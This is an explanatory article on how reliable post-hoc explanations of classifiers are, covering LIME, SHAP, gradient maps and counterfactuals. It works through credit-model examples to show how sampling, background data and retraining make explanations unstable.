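# How reliable are explanations of classifiers, and how does training data affect them?

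## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what would make one reliable?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applicants into likely or unlikely to repay. Most classifiers learn their rule from past cases, and that rule may consist of millions of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a classifier's output that a separate method produces after training. It may list the features that counted most or state what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these explanations to justify decisions to the people concerned and to show regulators that they comply with the law. But because the separate method makes approximations of its own, an explanation can misdescribe the classifier, and it can change when nothing of substance has changed.

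### A credit model and one refused applicant

Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will default. It trains a model on records of past loans, each containing the borrower's features and a label for whether the borrower defaulted. (The German Credit dataset, a widely used public example, describes 1,000 applicants by twenty features.) Training searches for the coefficients that minimize the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Under the common log loss, a borrower given a 64 percent chance of default adds 0.45 to the total if he defaulted and 1.02 if he repaid.

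The bank's model uses five features. It multiplies each by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant of 0.22 to get a score, and converts the score into a probability of default. A score of zero corresponds to a probability of 50 percent, and the bank refuses anyone with a higher probability.

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio (% of income) | 50 | 30 | +0.03 | +0.60 |
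| Loan duration (months) | 48 | 24 | +0.02 | +0.48 |
| Income (£1,000s) | 30 | 40 | −0.04 | +0.40 |
| Savings (£1,000s) | 2 | 8 | −0.05 | +0.30 |
| Years in current job | 8 | 6 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

This applicant scores 0.58, which corresponds to a 64 percent chance of default, and the bank turns her down. Someone with the average value for every feature would score −1.0, or a 27 percent chance. The last column multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's distance from the average, and its entries add up to 1.58, the difference between the two scores.

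This model is useful as an example because it is so simple that we can see the right answer directly, and it hardly needs an explainer. A random forest or a neural network has no such table from which to read the answer.

### What the main methods return

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which imitates the classifier near one input with a model simple enough to read. The method generates random variations of the application, runs the classifier on each, gives more weight to variations close to the original, and fits a linear model to the results. Formally, the explanation of input $x$ is

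$$\xi(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{g \in G}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad L(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $G$ is the family of simple models allowed as explanations, and $g$ is one of them. Each $z$ is a variation of $x$, and $z'$ is a simplified version of $z$ made of ones and zeros. For example, an entry in $z'$ might be 1 if income stays between £25,000 and £35,000, and 0 otherwise. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ moves away from $x$. $L$ is the weighted squared error of $g$ in imitating $f$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, in practice a cap on the number of features with a non-zero weight in $g$. The user gets a short list of features with their weights.

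SHAP starts from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. With $d$ features, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr), \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z\bigl[f(x_S, Z_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

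$S$ runs over every subset of the other features, and $|S|$ is the number of features in it. The term in the large brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the subset. The fraction in front weights these changes so that every subset size has the same total weight. With five features, for example, the empty set has a weight of 1/5, and the six two-feature sets have a weight of 1/30 each, which also adds up to 1/5.

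Most models cannot run with only some of the features, so SHAP keeps the applicant's own values $x_S$ for the features in $S$ and fills in the rest, $\bar S$, from other people's records. $Z$ is a row from the background data, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output over those rows. For a linear model, this gives the last column of the table, with the background averages as the point of comparison. For other models, five features require 16 subsets per feature and twenty require 524,288, so practical versions use a sample of the subsets.

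A gradient map gives the slope of the model's output with respect to each input, which for an image means each pixel. For the credit model, the slopes are the coefficients. Ranked by size, years in the current job comes first and loan duration last, whereas SHAP ranks the debt ratio first and years in the current job last. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. A slope describes the effect of one more unit, so it depends on the units used (if loan duration were measured in years, its coefficient would be 0.24, the largest of all). SHAP describes how far this applicant is from the background.

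A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The same is true of the applicant above, who would also have got the loan with a debt ratio of 30 percent. Several counterfactuals can be true at once, so someone has to choose which one to give the applicant.

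Two other kinds of explanation use concepts and training examples instead of input features. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) score human concepts, such as stripes in a classifier that recognises zebras. The user supplies pictures with the concept and random pictures without it, and a linear classifier learns to separate the two groups using the network's internal activations. This gives a direction in the activations for "more striped". The concept score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the zebra output. Training-point rankings instead order the training examples by their influence on a prediction. Koh and Liang (2017) estimate which examples were most responsible in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. In the convention of *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling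 Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that the model would have been less confident in its prediction without the example. For the refused applicant, the top-ranked example might be a past borrower with a long loan and heavy debts who defaulted.

### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. One way to test it is to change the input and see whether the explanation predicts the change in output. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turn this into a number:

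$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $\Phi$ is the explanation written as one slope per feature, and $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the change in output that those slopes imply. If the applicant's debt ratio falls by 20 points, the true slope of 0.03 implies a drop of 0.60 in the score. The score does drop by 0.60, so the error is zero. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) use a test that suits ranked lists better. They add noise to every feature outside the top *k* and measure how far the predicted probability moves. A large move means the list has left out features that matter to the prediction.

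Stability is how little an explanation changes under a change that should not matter. It is much easier to measure than fidelity, because measuring it takes only two explanations and no knowledge of the right answer, but a method can easily be stable without being faithful. For example, a method that attributed every refusal by every model to income alone would give the same output after a rerun, a shift in the input or retraining. Yet it would imply that the 20-point cut in the debt ratio has no effect, a squared error of 0.36. Yeh and colleagues make the general point that a constant explanation has the best possible sensitivity score.

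A milder form of this problem occurs in ordinary use. Some SHAP users replace the background rows with a few cluster averages, known as a K-means summary. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that this greatly reduces the variation between runs. They also compared the results with SHAP computed on the full training data. For a decision tree trained on a large credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than a reference level in 89 percent of comparisons with the summary, against 6 percent with randomly drawn rows. The summary's results are arguably answers to a different question rather than errors, because a different background defines a different Shapley value. But a user who looked only at agreement between runs would have chosen the summary without noticing this change.

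### Three changes that test stability

"Stable" means little until one says under what change. Three are in common use, and an unstable result means something different in each.

Rerunning an explainer on the same model and input changes only the random draws inside the method, so any variation in the explanation is noise from the explainer and carries no information about the model. Hwang and colleagues show how large this variation can be with a loan applicant whom a neural network trained on the German Credit data refuses with high confidence. One SHAP run ranked her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run on the same network ranked savings status, checking account status and credit history highest.

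In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) test how stable an explanation is by searching near an input for the point where the explanation changes most relative to the distance moved. For a photograph of a dog, they found a nearly identical picture that the classifier assigned to the same breed with almost the same probability (0.7307 against 0.7308), but the gradient map looked completely different. Some instability of this kind is correct, however. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits at 3 on one feature. Inputs at 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, which may use different features, and a high-fidelity explanation should reflect that.

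The explanation for an applicant can also change when the bank retrains the model with another random seed or another sample of borrowers. The old and new models may be equally accurate, and both in the Rashomon set (all models of a given class whose loss is close to the best), yet rely on different features. Two conflicting explanations can then each be correct for their own model, but the old one may no longer help an applicant who acted on it.

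Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, also consider redundant features, such as the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and gradual drift in the data. Both usually affect the explanation through a retrained model or new background rows. Stability depends on the attribution method as well as the change. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) compares a stability claim that does not name its attribution method to a claim of statistical significance that does not name the test.

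### Measuring how far two explanations agree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 said the set of top features was the most critical information they rely on, and 18 looked closely at the order of the features. All but one said that the raw values from different methods are not comparable, so most measures of agreement use rankings.

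Suppose the bank reruns SHAP for the refused applicant with only ten background rows, which happen to have different averages: an income of £45,000, a debt ratio of 34 percent, savings of £12,000, loans of 30 months and five years in the job. The contributions change even though the model is the same.

| Feature | First run | Rank | Second run | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | +0.60 | 1 | +0.48 | 3 |
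| Loan duration | +0.48 | 2 | +0.36 | 4 |
| Income | +0.40 | 3 | +0.60 | 1 |
| Savings | +0.30 | 4 | +0.50 | 2 |
| Years in current job | −0.20 | 5 | −0.30 | 5 |

Top-k overlap is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their *k* most important, ignoring sign. The two top threes share debt ratio and income, so the top-3 overlap is 2/3, or 0.67. (Some papers use the Jaccard index, which divides by the number of distinct features on either list and gives 2/4 = 0.50 here.) The overlap depends heavily on *k*. For these two runs it is 0 at *k* = 1 and *k* = 2, 0.67 at *k* = 3 and 1 at *k* = 4. Two random rankings of *d* features have an expected overlap of *k*/*d*, which is 0.60 for the top three here, so 0.67 is only slightly above chance.

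In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) run the explainer 50 times and treat each feature's scores as a distribution. They then report the largest *k* for which the distributions of the top *k* features are clearly separated, rather than fixing *k* in advance. The ranking can be trusted down to that position.

Rank correlation takes in the whole list. Spearman's version is

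$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

where $D_i$ is the difference between feature *i*'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In the table four features move by two places and one stays put, so the squared differences add up to 16 and $\rho$ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.20. Unlike top-k overlap, it counts a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as a swap at the top.

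The same formula gives a correlation of −0.90 between the rankings from the first SHAP run and the gradient method for the same model. Krishna and colleagues also found negative correlations on real data. For a neural network trained on criminal-risk records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods they compared had negative correlations for at least some defendants.

### What the model uses and what is true of the world

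Readers of explanations often confuse the features that drive a model's output with the features that matter in the world the data came from. The coefficient on loan duration shows how duration affects the output of the bank's model, but not whether long loans cause people to default, since people in difficulty may ask for longer loans. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about counterfactuals, which describe what a model has learned, and a model could in principle learn to rate Capricorns as more trustworthy. It might also rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without a meaningful link to the task.

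The distinction affects how one should compute SHAP. The formula above fills in absent features without regard to the known ones. The alternative uses values typical of people with the same known values, which spreads credit across correlated features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so the first version of SHAP gave it zero credit. The second version gave it some credit because it correlates with features the model uses.

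Chen and colleagues then tested both versions on two tasks. With a loan model, they reset each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one after another, and the predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the first version. With gene data from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the second version recovered more of the 40. Both tests used linear models and the drug response was artificial, so the size of each advantage may not carry over to other cases. The reason for the difference should still apply. Changing a feature that the model doesn't use cannot change its decision, but a gene that the model doesn't use may still be one of the causes of the drug response.

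Fidelity concerns only the first question. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give the example of an image classifier that responds partly to background noise. An engineer debugging the classifier needs the explanation to include the noisy pixels, while a scientist hoping to learn about the objects in the pictures needs it to leave them out.

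## Why can an explanation change when the model has not?

LIME and most practical versions of SHAP choose at random, mainly when selecting the inputs on which to query the model, so two runs on the same model and applicant can give different explanations. Even without this randomness, an explanation can change when the applicant's details change by a trivial amount. In that case, the model itself may be the cause.

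### Where chance enters LIME

LIME fits a weighted linear model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of one input. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps for tabular data. To explain the refused applicant's score, LIME would draw, say, 1,000 made-up borrowers, sampling each feature independently from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and spread in the training data. It would weight the borrowers by closeness to the applicant, select a few features, usually with the lasso (a regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero), and then fit the final regression. Only the draw is random, but the weighting and the selection determine how much that randomness affects the explanation.

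When users want LIME to report ranges, such as an income between £25,000 and £35,000, it has to make a second random draw. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that after LIME picks a range, it must pick an exact value inside it at random before it can query the model. Under the bank's model, the scores of two made-up borrowers in the same income range can differ by up to 0.40 for that reason alone. The regression has the same input for both, so the difference acts as noise.

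Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that LIME is "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weighting. Weighting reduces the influence of distant points, but it also means that fewer points count. Suppose the made-up borrowers scatter around the applicant with a standard deviation of one unit on each of five features, and the weights follow the original formula, $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the applicant and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. By the usual formula for weighted averages, 1,000 points then carry about as much information as 230 equally weighted points when $\sigma$ = 1, and as 20 when $\sigma$ = 0.5. With twenty features and $\sigma$ = 1, they carry about as much as 3. The numbers are lower still for an unusual applicant, because the tabular version of LIME centres its draws on the average borrower.

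A wide kernel avoids this problem. The LIME package's default width, according to its documentation, grows with the square root of the number of features, so most of the points still influence the explanation. But with many features, nearly all the points lie at a similar distance from the applicant (mostly between 3 and 6 units in the twenty-feature example), so a wide kernel gives them similar weights and the explanation is no longer local. When Visani and colleagues applied LIME to a credit model with 100 features, almost all of the features came out as equally important.

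In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) show that LIME can miss the features that matter locally when it samples too widely around a case. They built data with eight features, in which a decision tree on the first three sorted the cases into six groups. Within each group, three particular features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. In several groups, LIME mostly returned the features that separate the groups and missed the ones that determined the label within them. When they narrowed the sampling range tenfold for one of these cases, LIME found the right three features.

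The lasso step can turn a small sampling difference into a different list of features. It adds features one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the model's output. It raises that feature's coefficient until a second feature is equally correlated with the unexplained part of the output, then adds the second feature and continues in the same way. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, tested this on a noiseless function, $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.70x_3$, with independent features and 1,000 random points. The features should enter in the order 1, 2, 3, but in about 20 percent of runs the third entered before the second. This is what their normal approximation would predict, because the true gap between the two correlations is 0.05 and its standard error with 1,000 points is about 0.06.

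Each choice of feature changes the unexplained remainder, so an accidental swap at one step affects the comparison at the next. In the early steps, the coefficients are still far below their final values and the remainder contains much of the true effects. An irrelevant feature can then correlate with the remainder by chance and be selected. If the user has asked for five features, it takes the place of a relevant one, which is then missing from the explanation. Sampling more points reduces the risk (S-LIME keeps sampling until each choice is statistically clear), but halving the standard error takes four times as many points.

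### How much LIME varies between runs

Zhou and colleagues repeatedly explained one prediction of a random forest trained on breast cancer data with 30 features, drawing 1,000 points per run. Only three features made the top five in all 100 runs. In a second set of 20 runs, the same two features always ranked in the top two, but pairs of runs agreed on which came first only 61 percent of the time. Across 50 patients, the average Jaccard index for the top five was 0.80, or roughly 4.4 shared features out of five. For a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements at 24 time points), the average index was 0.34, or about 2.5 shared features out of five.

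Visani and colleagues proposed two indices so that users could check this for themselves. Both require running LIME $m$ times on the same case. The Variables Stability Index is the average top-k overlap over all pairs of runs,

$$\text{VSI} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{p}$$

where $F_a$ is the set of features that run $a$ selected and $p$ is the number of features each run selects. The Coefficients Stability Index compares the sizes of the effects. For each feature, it takes every pair of runs that selected the feature, computes a 95 percent confidence interval for the coefficient in each run, and records how often the two intervals overlap. The index is the average over features. The authors turned to intervals because the standard test for equal coefficients fails for ridge regression, the penalized regression LIME uses in its last step, whose estimates are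 biased by an amount that depends on the points drawn.

The indices were tested on loan records from several Italian financial institutions, using a tree-based model with 20 features and ten runs of LIME per setting. For the same borrower, one choice of kernel width and penalty gave consistent explanations, while another gave explanations that conflicted from run to run. However, the coefficient index can give imprecise estimates a good score, because drawing fewer points widens the confidence intervals and wider intervals overlap more easily.

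A good stability score for one model is also a poor guide to the score for another. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) computed the Variables Stability Index for explanations of two types of classifier, a neural network and boosted trees, on the same datasets. LIME's scores for the two had a rank correlation of only about 0.43, compared with 0.88 for the method the paper proposes. LIME is sometimes stable, however. When Zhang and colleagues ran it 50 times on a random forest trained to imitate COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, it consistently selected the same five features.

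An explanation can depend much more on where the sample points come from than on random variation between samples. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, compared the two effects on a random forest that predicted income from six features. The reference explanation for each of 250 people used 1,500 points resampled from the 150 most similar training records. Drawing a new sample from the same records changed the top feature in 8.0 percent of cases. Using LIME's own generator, which draws from the whole population's distribution, changed it in 90.0 percent.

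Burger argues that neither set of coefficients is necessarily wrong, since a curved function has different best linear approximations over different regions. But the coefficients fitted to LIME's own points described the model's behaviour near the person less accurately. On the 50 most similar people held back from training, the squared error in imitating the forest was 0.017 with LIME's generator and 0.006 with the local records. The comparison changes several things at once, including the spread of the points and the combinations of features, so we can't tell which of them is responsible.

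### Why SHAP depends on its background data

SHAP's definition has no selection step of this kind. Once the background rows are fixed, its target is a single set of numbers, but those numbers depend on the rows. An example is the function $f = x_1 \times x_2$ at the input (1, 1), with absent features filled in from a single background row.

| Features kept from the input | Background row (0, 0) | Background row (1, 0) |
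|---|---|---|
| None | f(0, 0) = 0 | f(1, 0) = 0 |
| $x_1$ only | f(1, 0) = 0 | f(1, 0) = 0 |
| $x_2$ only | f(0, 1) = 0 | f(1, 1) = 1 |
| Both | f(1, 1) = 1 | f(1, 1) = 1 |
| **Attributions to $x_1$, $x_2$** | **0.5, 0.5** | **0, 1** |

With two features, each attribution is the average of the change in output when the feature is added first and the change when it is added second. The output changes only when both features are added to the background row (0, 0), so they receive equal attributions. If the background is (1, 0) instead, $x_1$ is already 1, and the whole difference in output is due to $x_2$.

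Both answers are valid. The first explains why the output is higher than for someone with neither property, and the second explains why it is higher than for someone who already has one. A lender faces the same choice when it decides whether to compare a refused applicant with all borrowers or only with those it accepted. For this reason, Hwang and colleagues treat the choice of background as a modelling decision.

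Even after someone has chosen the population, a random sample from it can give slightly wrong attributions. Suppose half the people in the population are (0, 0) and half are (1, 0). The correct attributions are then the average of the two columns, 0.25 and 0.75. A random sample of ten rows might contain seven of the first kind and three of the second, which would give 0.35 and 0.65. A second sample would probably give different values.

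Most versions of SHAP also sample the subsets of features, but with few features they can try them all. This may explain why SHAP looks steady in some tests. Conti and colleagues ran several explainers 50 times on each of 50 cases and found that SHAP's values were identical to within rounding on two of the four datasets. For a random forest on those two datasets, SHAP's ranking of features was reliable further down the list than LIME's in every case. They gave the methods the same background dataset, so they measured only the noise that remains when the background is fixed.

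### How often SHAP's rankings change

Hwang and colleagues redrew the background each time, using 100 rows, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials. They tested five types of model on four datasets: German Credit, a diabetes dataset, US census records for predicting income, and Give Me Some Credit, for predicting serious payment problems within two years. To separate the sources of variation, they used two seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random draws. Changing only the model seed retrains the model, while changing only the explainer seed redraws the background rows for the same model. They ran each setting five times, which gave ten pairs of explanations per person.

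They judged whether a difference between two explanations was large by comparing it with a reference level. For Euclidean distance, this was the typical distance between two vectors that spread the same total importance over the features at random. For rankings, it was the average disagreement between two orders made by randomly disturbing one common order. They varied the settings of both random models and counted two explanations as different when their distance or disagreement exceeded the lowest resulting level.

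Measured by Euclidean distance, the share of pairs above the reference level rounded to 0 percent for every dataset and model. Measured by the top three features, the share for the Give Me Some Credit dataset ranged from 10 to 65 percent, depending on the model and on which of three methods was used to choose real background rows.

The contrast is partly due to the two reference levels. For Give Me Some Credit, the formula for the Euclidean level gives about 0.125, while explanations from random backgrounds were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from the explanation with the full training data. These distances could be ten times larger and still fall below the level. Replacing a single feature in the top three is enough to exceed the ranking level, so the 10 to 65 percent is how often the top three were not the same three features. A reader of the list would still notice this change, and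 it can happen when the attributions barely move. In Give Me Some Credit, only 6.7 percent of borrowers had payment problems, and many attributions are small and close together, so a shift of a few thousandths can reorder them.

Results for one neural network, an FT-Transformer, with randomly drawn background rows show how much the datasets differ:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs with a different top three | Pairs with a different leading feature |
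|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| Census income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On the two small datasets, most changes in the top three features were in second or third place. On Give Me Some Credit, even the top feature differed in 42.9 percent of comparisons, and for 67.7 percent of borrowers it was not the same in all five runs. Choosing 100 rows that together resemble the full data reduced the 42.9 percent to 32.0 percent.

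Explanations vary less with more background rows, as one would expect if sampling error is the cause. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49 percent with 100 rows to 19 percent with 1,600. On the diabetes data, it fell to about zero with the full training set as background. On German Credit, 9 to 13 percent of pairs still differed with the full set, because its sixteen features have 65,536 subsets and the method tried only 1,024 of them.

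A high-confidence prediction can still have an unstable explanation. Predictions with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 generally had less stable explanations than those above 0.9 or below 0.1, but on Give Me Some Credit several models showed the reverse. The refused German Credit applicant whose two runs shared no top-three feature had a predicted risk of 94 percent. Over five runs, her number of existing credits ranked from second to eleventh, and no feature made the top three more than three times. But her case is extreme. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

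Which seed matters more depends on the dataset. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did on the two small datasets, but less on the two large ones. A plausible reason is that retrained models differ less when they have tens of thousands of training rows, while the background stays at 100 rows regardless of the dataset's size. This cannot be established from four datasets that also differ in subject and class balance, and there were exceptions for some models. Still, the pattern suggests that a bank with a large loan book would gain more from improving the explainer than from making training more consistent.

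The product function also shows why the K-means summaries mentioned earlier give repeatable attributions that differ from the full-data result. With the background rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), the input (1, 1) gets attributions of 0.25 and 0.25. If a one-row summary replaces both rows with their average, (0.5, 0.5), the attributions become 0.375 and 0.375 on every run. A linear model would give the same attributions with the summary as with the full background, but for other models the output at an average row is not the average output. The 89 percent departure reported earlier for a decision tree was typical of the five models on Give Me Some Credit, which ranged from 78 to 90 percent.

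### When the input shifts slightly

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed what Conti and colleagues call the first stability metric for explanations of single predictions. It borrows the idea of a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. For an input $x$ with explanation $\phi(x)$, their search for the worst nearby input $x'$ gives the local estimate

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

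By this measure, small changes to images of handwritten digits significantly affected all the methods tested, LIME most of all. In a two-feature example, LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations for a linear classifier and erratic ones for a neural network.

The measure was influential, but it has a flaw when the explainer is random. If two runs of LIME on the same input differ by 0.02, then two inputs 0.001 apart will have a ratio of around 20 even if the model treats them identically, and the ratio grows without limit as the inputs get closer. A high value for LIME may therefore reflect the explainer's randomness as well as sensitivity to the input. Critics cited by Conti and colleagues object that the measure also relies on the model behaving similarly at nearby inputs, which it may not do.

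Gradient maps can change abruptly even though they involve no random draws. Many neural networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass the input unchanged when it is positive. As long as the same units stay active, the network is a linear function with fixed slopes. When a small shift in the input switches a unit on or off, the slopes jump to new values, although the output is continuous. A network with one such unit can compute $f = x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, which is the larger of the two inputs.

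| Input | Output | Gradient | SHAP, background (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1.00) | 1.01 | 1, 0 | 0.510, 0.500 |
| (0.99, 1.00) | 1.00 | 0, 1 | 0.495, 0.505 |

The output changes by 0.01, but the gradient explanation reverses completely. The Lipschitz ratio for this pair is about 71, and it can grow without limit as the two inputs get closer to the border. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that small input changes can greatly alter such explanations, and proposed training networks so that their slopes change slowly. This is a stricter requirement than a slowly changing output, which this function already has.

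SHAP's values hardly move in the example because they are built from differences in output, not from slopes. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) prove a general bound on this movement for SHAP with absent features set to zero. If the model's output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, SHAP's values with $d$ features never change by more than $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ per unit. For the function above, $L$ = 1 and $d$ = 2, so a shift of 0.02 can move the SHAP values by at most 0.057, and it moves them by 0.016. Khan, Hill and colleagues also prove a version for models whose output stays within the limit $L$ only for most pairs of inputs. Even a small change in the values can change the ranking, as it does in the table, where the two features swap places.

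Averaging over nearby inputs also removes the jump. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gives about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53) for the two inputs if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that explanations from SmoothGrad and a continuous form of LIME cannot change faster than the model's largest gradient divided by twice the noise's standard deviation. Explanations are therefore steadier when the noise is larger or the model's gradients are smaller.

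Both theorems support a common reply to complaints about unstable explanations: if a model's response changes sharply between nearby inputs, its explanation should too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves asked whether explanations should be robust if the model is not. The reply does not justify differences between reruns, where the model and the input stay the same, but it is often right about shifts in the input. For example, a tiny increase in $x_2$ has no effect on the output at (1.01, 1.00) but has its full effect at (0.99, 1.00), so both gradients are correct.

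They are correct only for tiny changes, however. At (1.01, 1.00), the gradient implies that raising $x_2$ by 0.5 would do nothing, but the output would rise from 1.01 to 1.50. An engineer who wants to know how the network computes its output at exactly this point needs the gradient, including its jump. But the gradient may mislead a loan applicant who needs to know what would happen if she paid off a few thousand pounds of debt, because the slope holds only until the next unit switches on.

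## Why does retraining the model change the explanation?

Even if an explainer involves no randomness, it can give a refused applicant different reasons after the bank retrains its model. Training usually includes random choices, such as which rows each tree uses or the starting weights of a neural network. These choices can affect which of several related features the model relies on, because the data often don't determine which it should use.

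### The Rashomon set

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ as

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \varepsilon \}$$

where $L(f)$ is the loss of model $f$ on held-out data, $L^*$ is the lowest loss in the class, and $\varepsilon$ is a margin that the analyst chooses. The term goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who pointed out in 2001 that many models can fit the same data equally well and yet suggest different explanations of it.

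The set can be very large. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) sets the margin as a percentage of the best tree's score. With only ten yes-or-no features and at most four levels of splits, more than $10^{12}$ trees may qualify. Many may make the same predictions with the splits in a different order, so the count alone doesn't measure how much the explanations differ. Nobody can list the whole set for neural networks, so researchers train a pool of networks and keep those close to the best.

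Two nearly identical features are enough to produce conflicting explanations. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the bank predicts the size of a borrower's losses from two measures of debt, $x_1$ from the application form and $x_2$ from a credit bureau. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The true loss is the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ plus noise with variance 1.

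| Model | Extra squared error | At ρ = 0.99 | Prediction for (2, 2) | SHAP for $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1 − ρ)/2 | 0.005 | 2 | 2, 0 |
| $x_2$ | (1 − ρ)/2 | 0.005 | 2 | 0, 2 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1, 1 |

The squared error of the one-feature models is only half a percent above the best possible value of 1. On 1,000 test cases, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0045, so a test could easily rank the models in the wrong order. If $x_2$ were an exact copy of $x_1$, no test on real borrowers could tell the models apart. The explanations of all three models attribute a total of 2 to debt and differ only in how they divide it between the two measures.

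### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about rankings of features. They write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, for example its average absolute SHAP value over many people. They then define three properties that a ranking might have:

- It is faithful to a model $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
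- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model.
- It is complete if, for every pair of features, it places one above the other.

The theorem applies to any class of models in which two features can be ordered either way, so that $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$ for one model $f$ and $\varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$ for another model $f'$. No ranking can be complete, stable and faithful for such a class. A complete ranking for $f$ must place one of the two features above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it also places $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But a ranking that is faithful to $f'$ must place $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction.

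The proof was checked with the program Lean and is correct, but it nearly restates its premise. If two models order two features differently, one fixed order can't match both. The important question is how often training produces such pairs of models.

Caraker and colleagues explain the change with a symmetry argument. If two features play identical roles in the data and the training method treats all columns alike, swapping their names changes nothing, so each must rank first with probability one half (ignoring exact ties). The argument is sound for perfectly matched features, but it doesn't depend on their correlation. Two uncorrelated features of exactly equal importance would also be ranked in random order across fresh samples. Correlation makes the problem worse because it lets a model shift a lot of weight from one feature to the other with almost no loss of accuracy.

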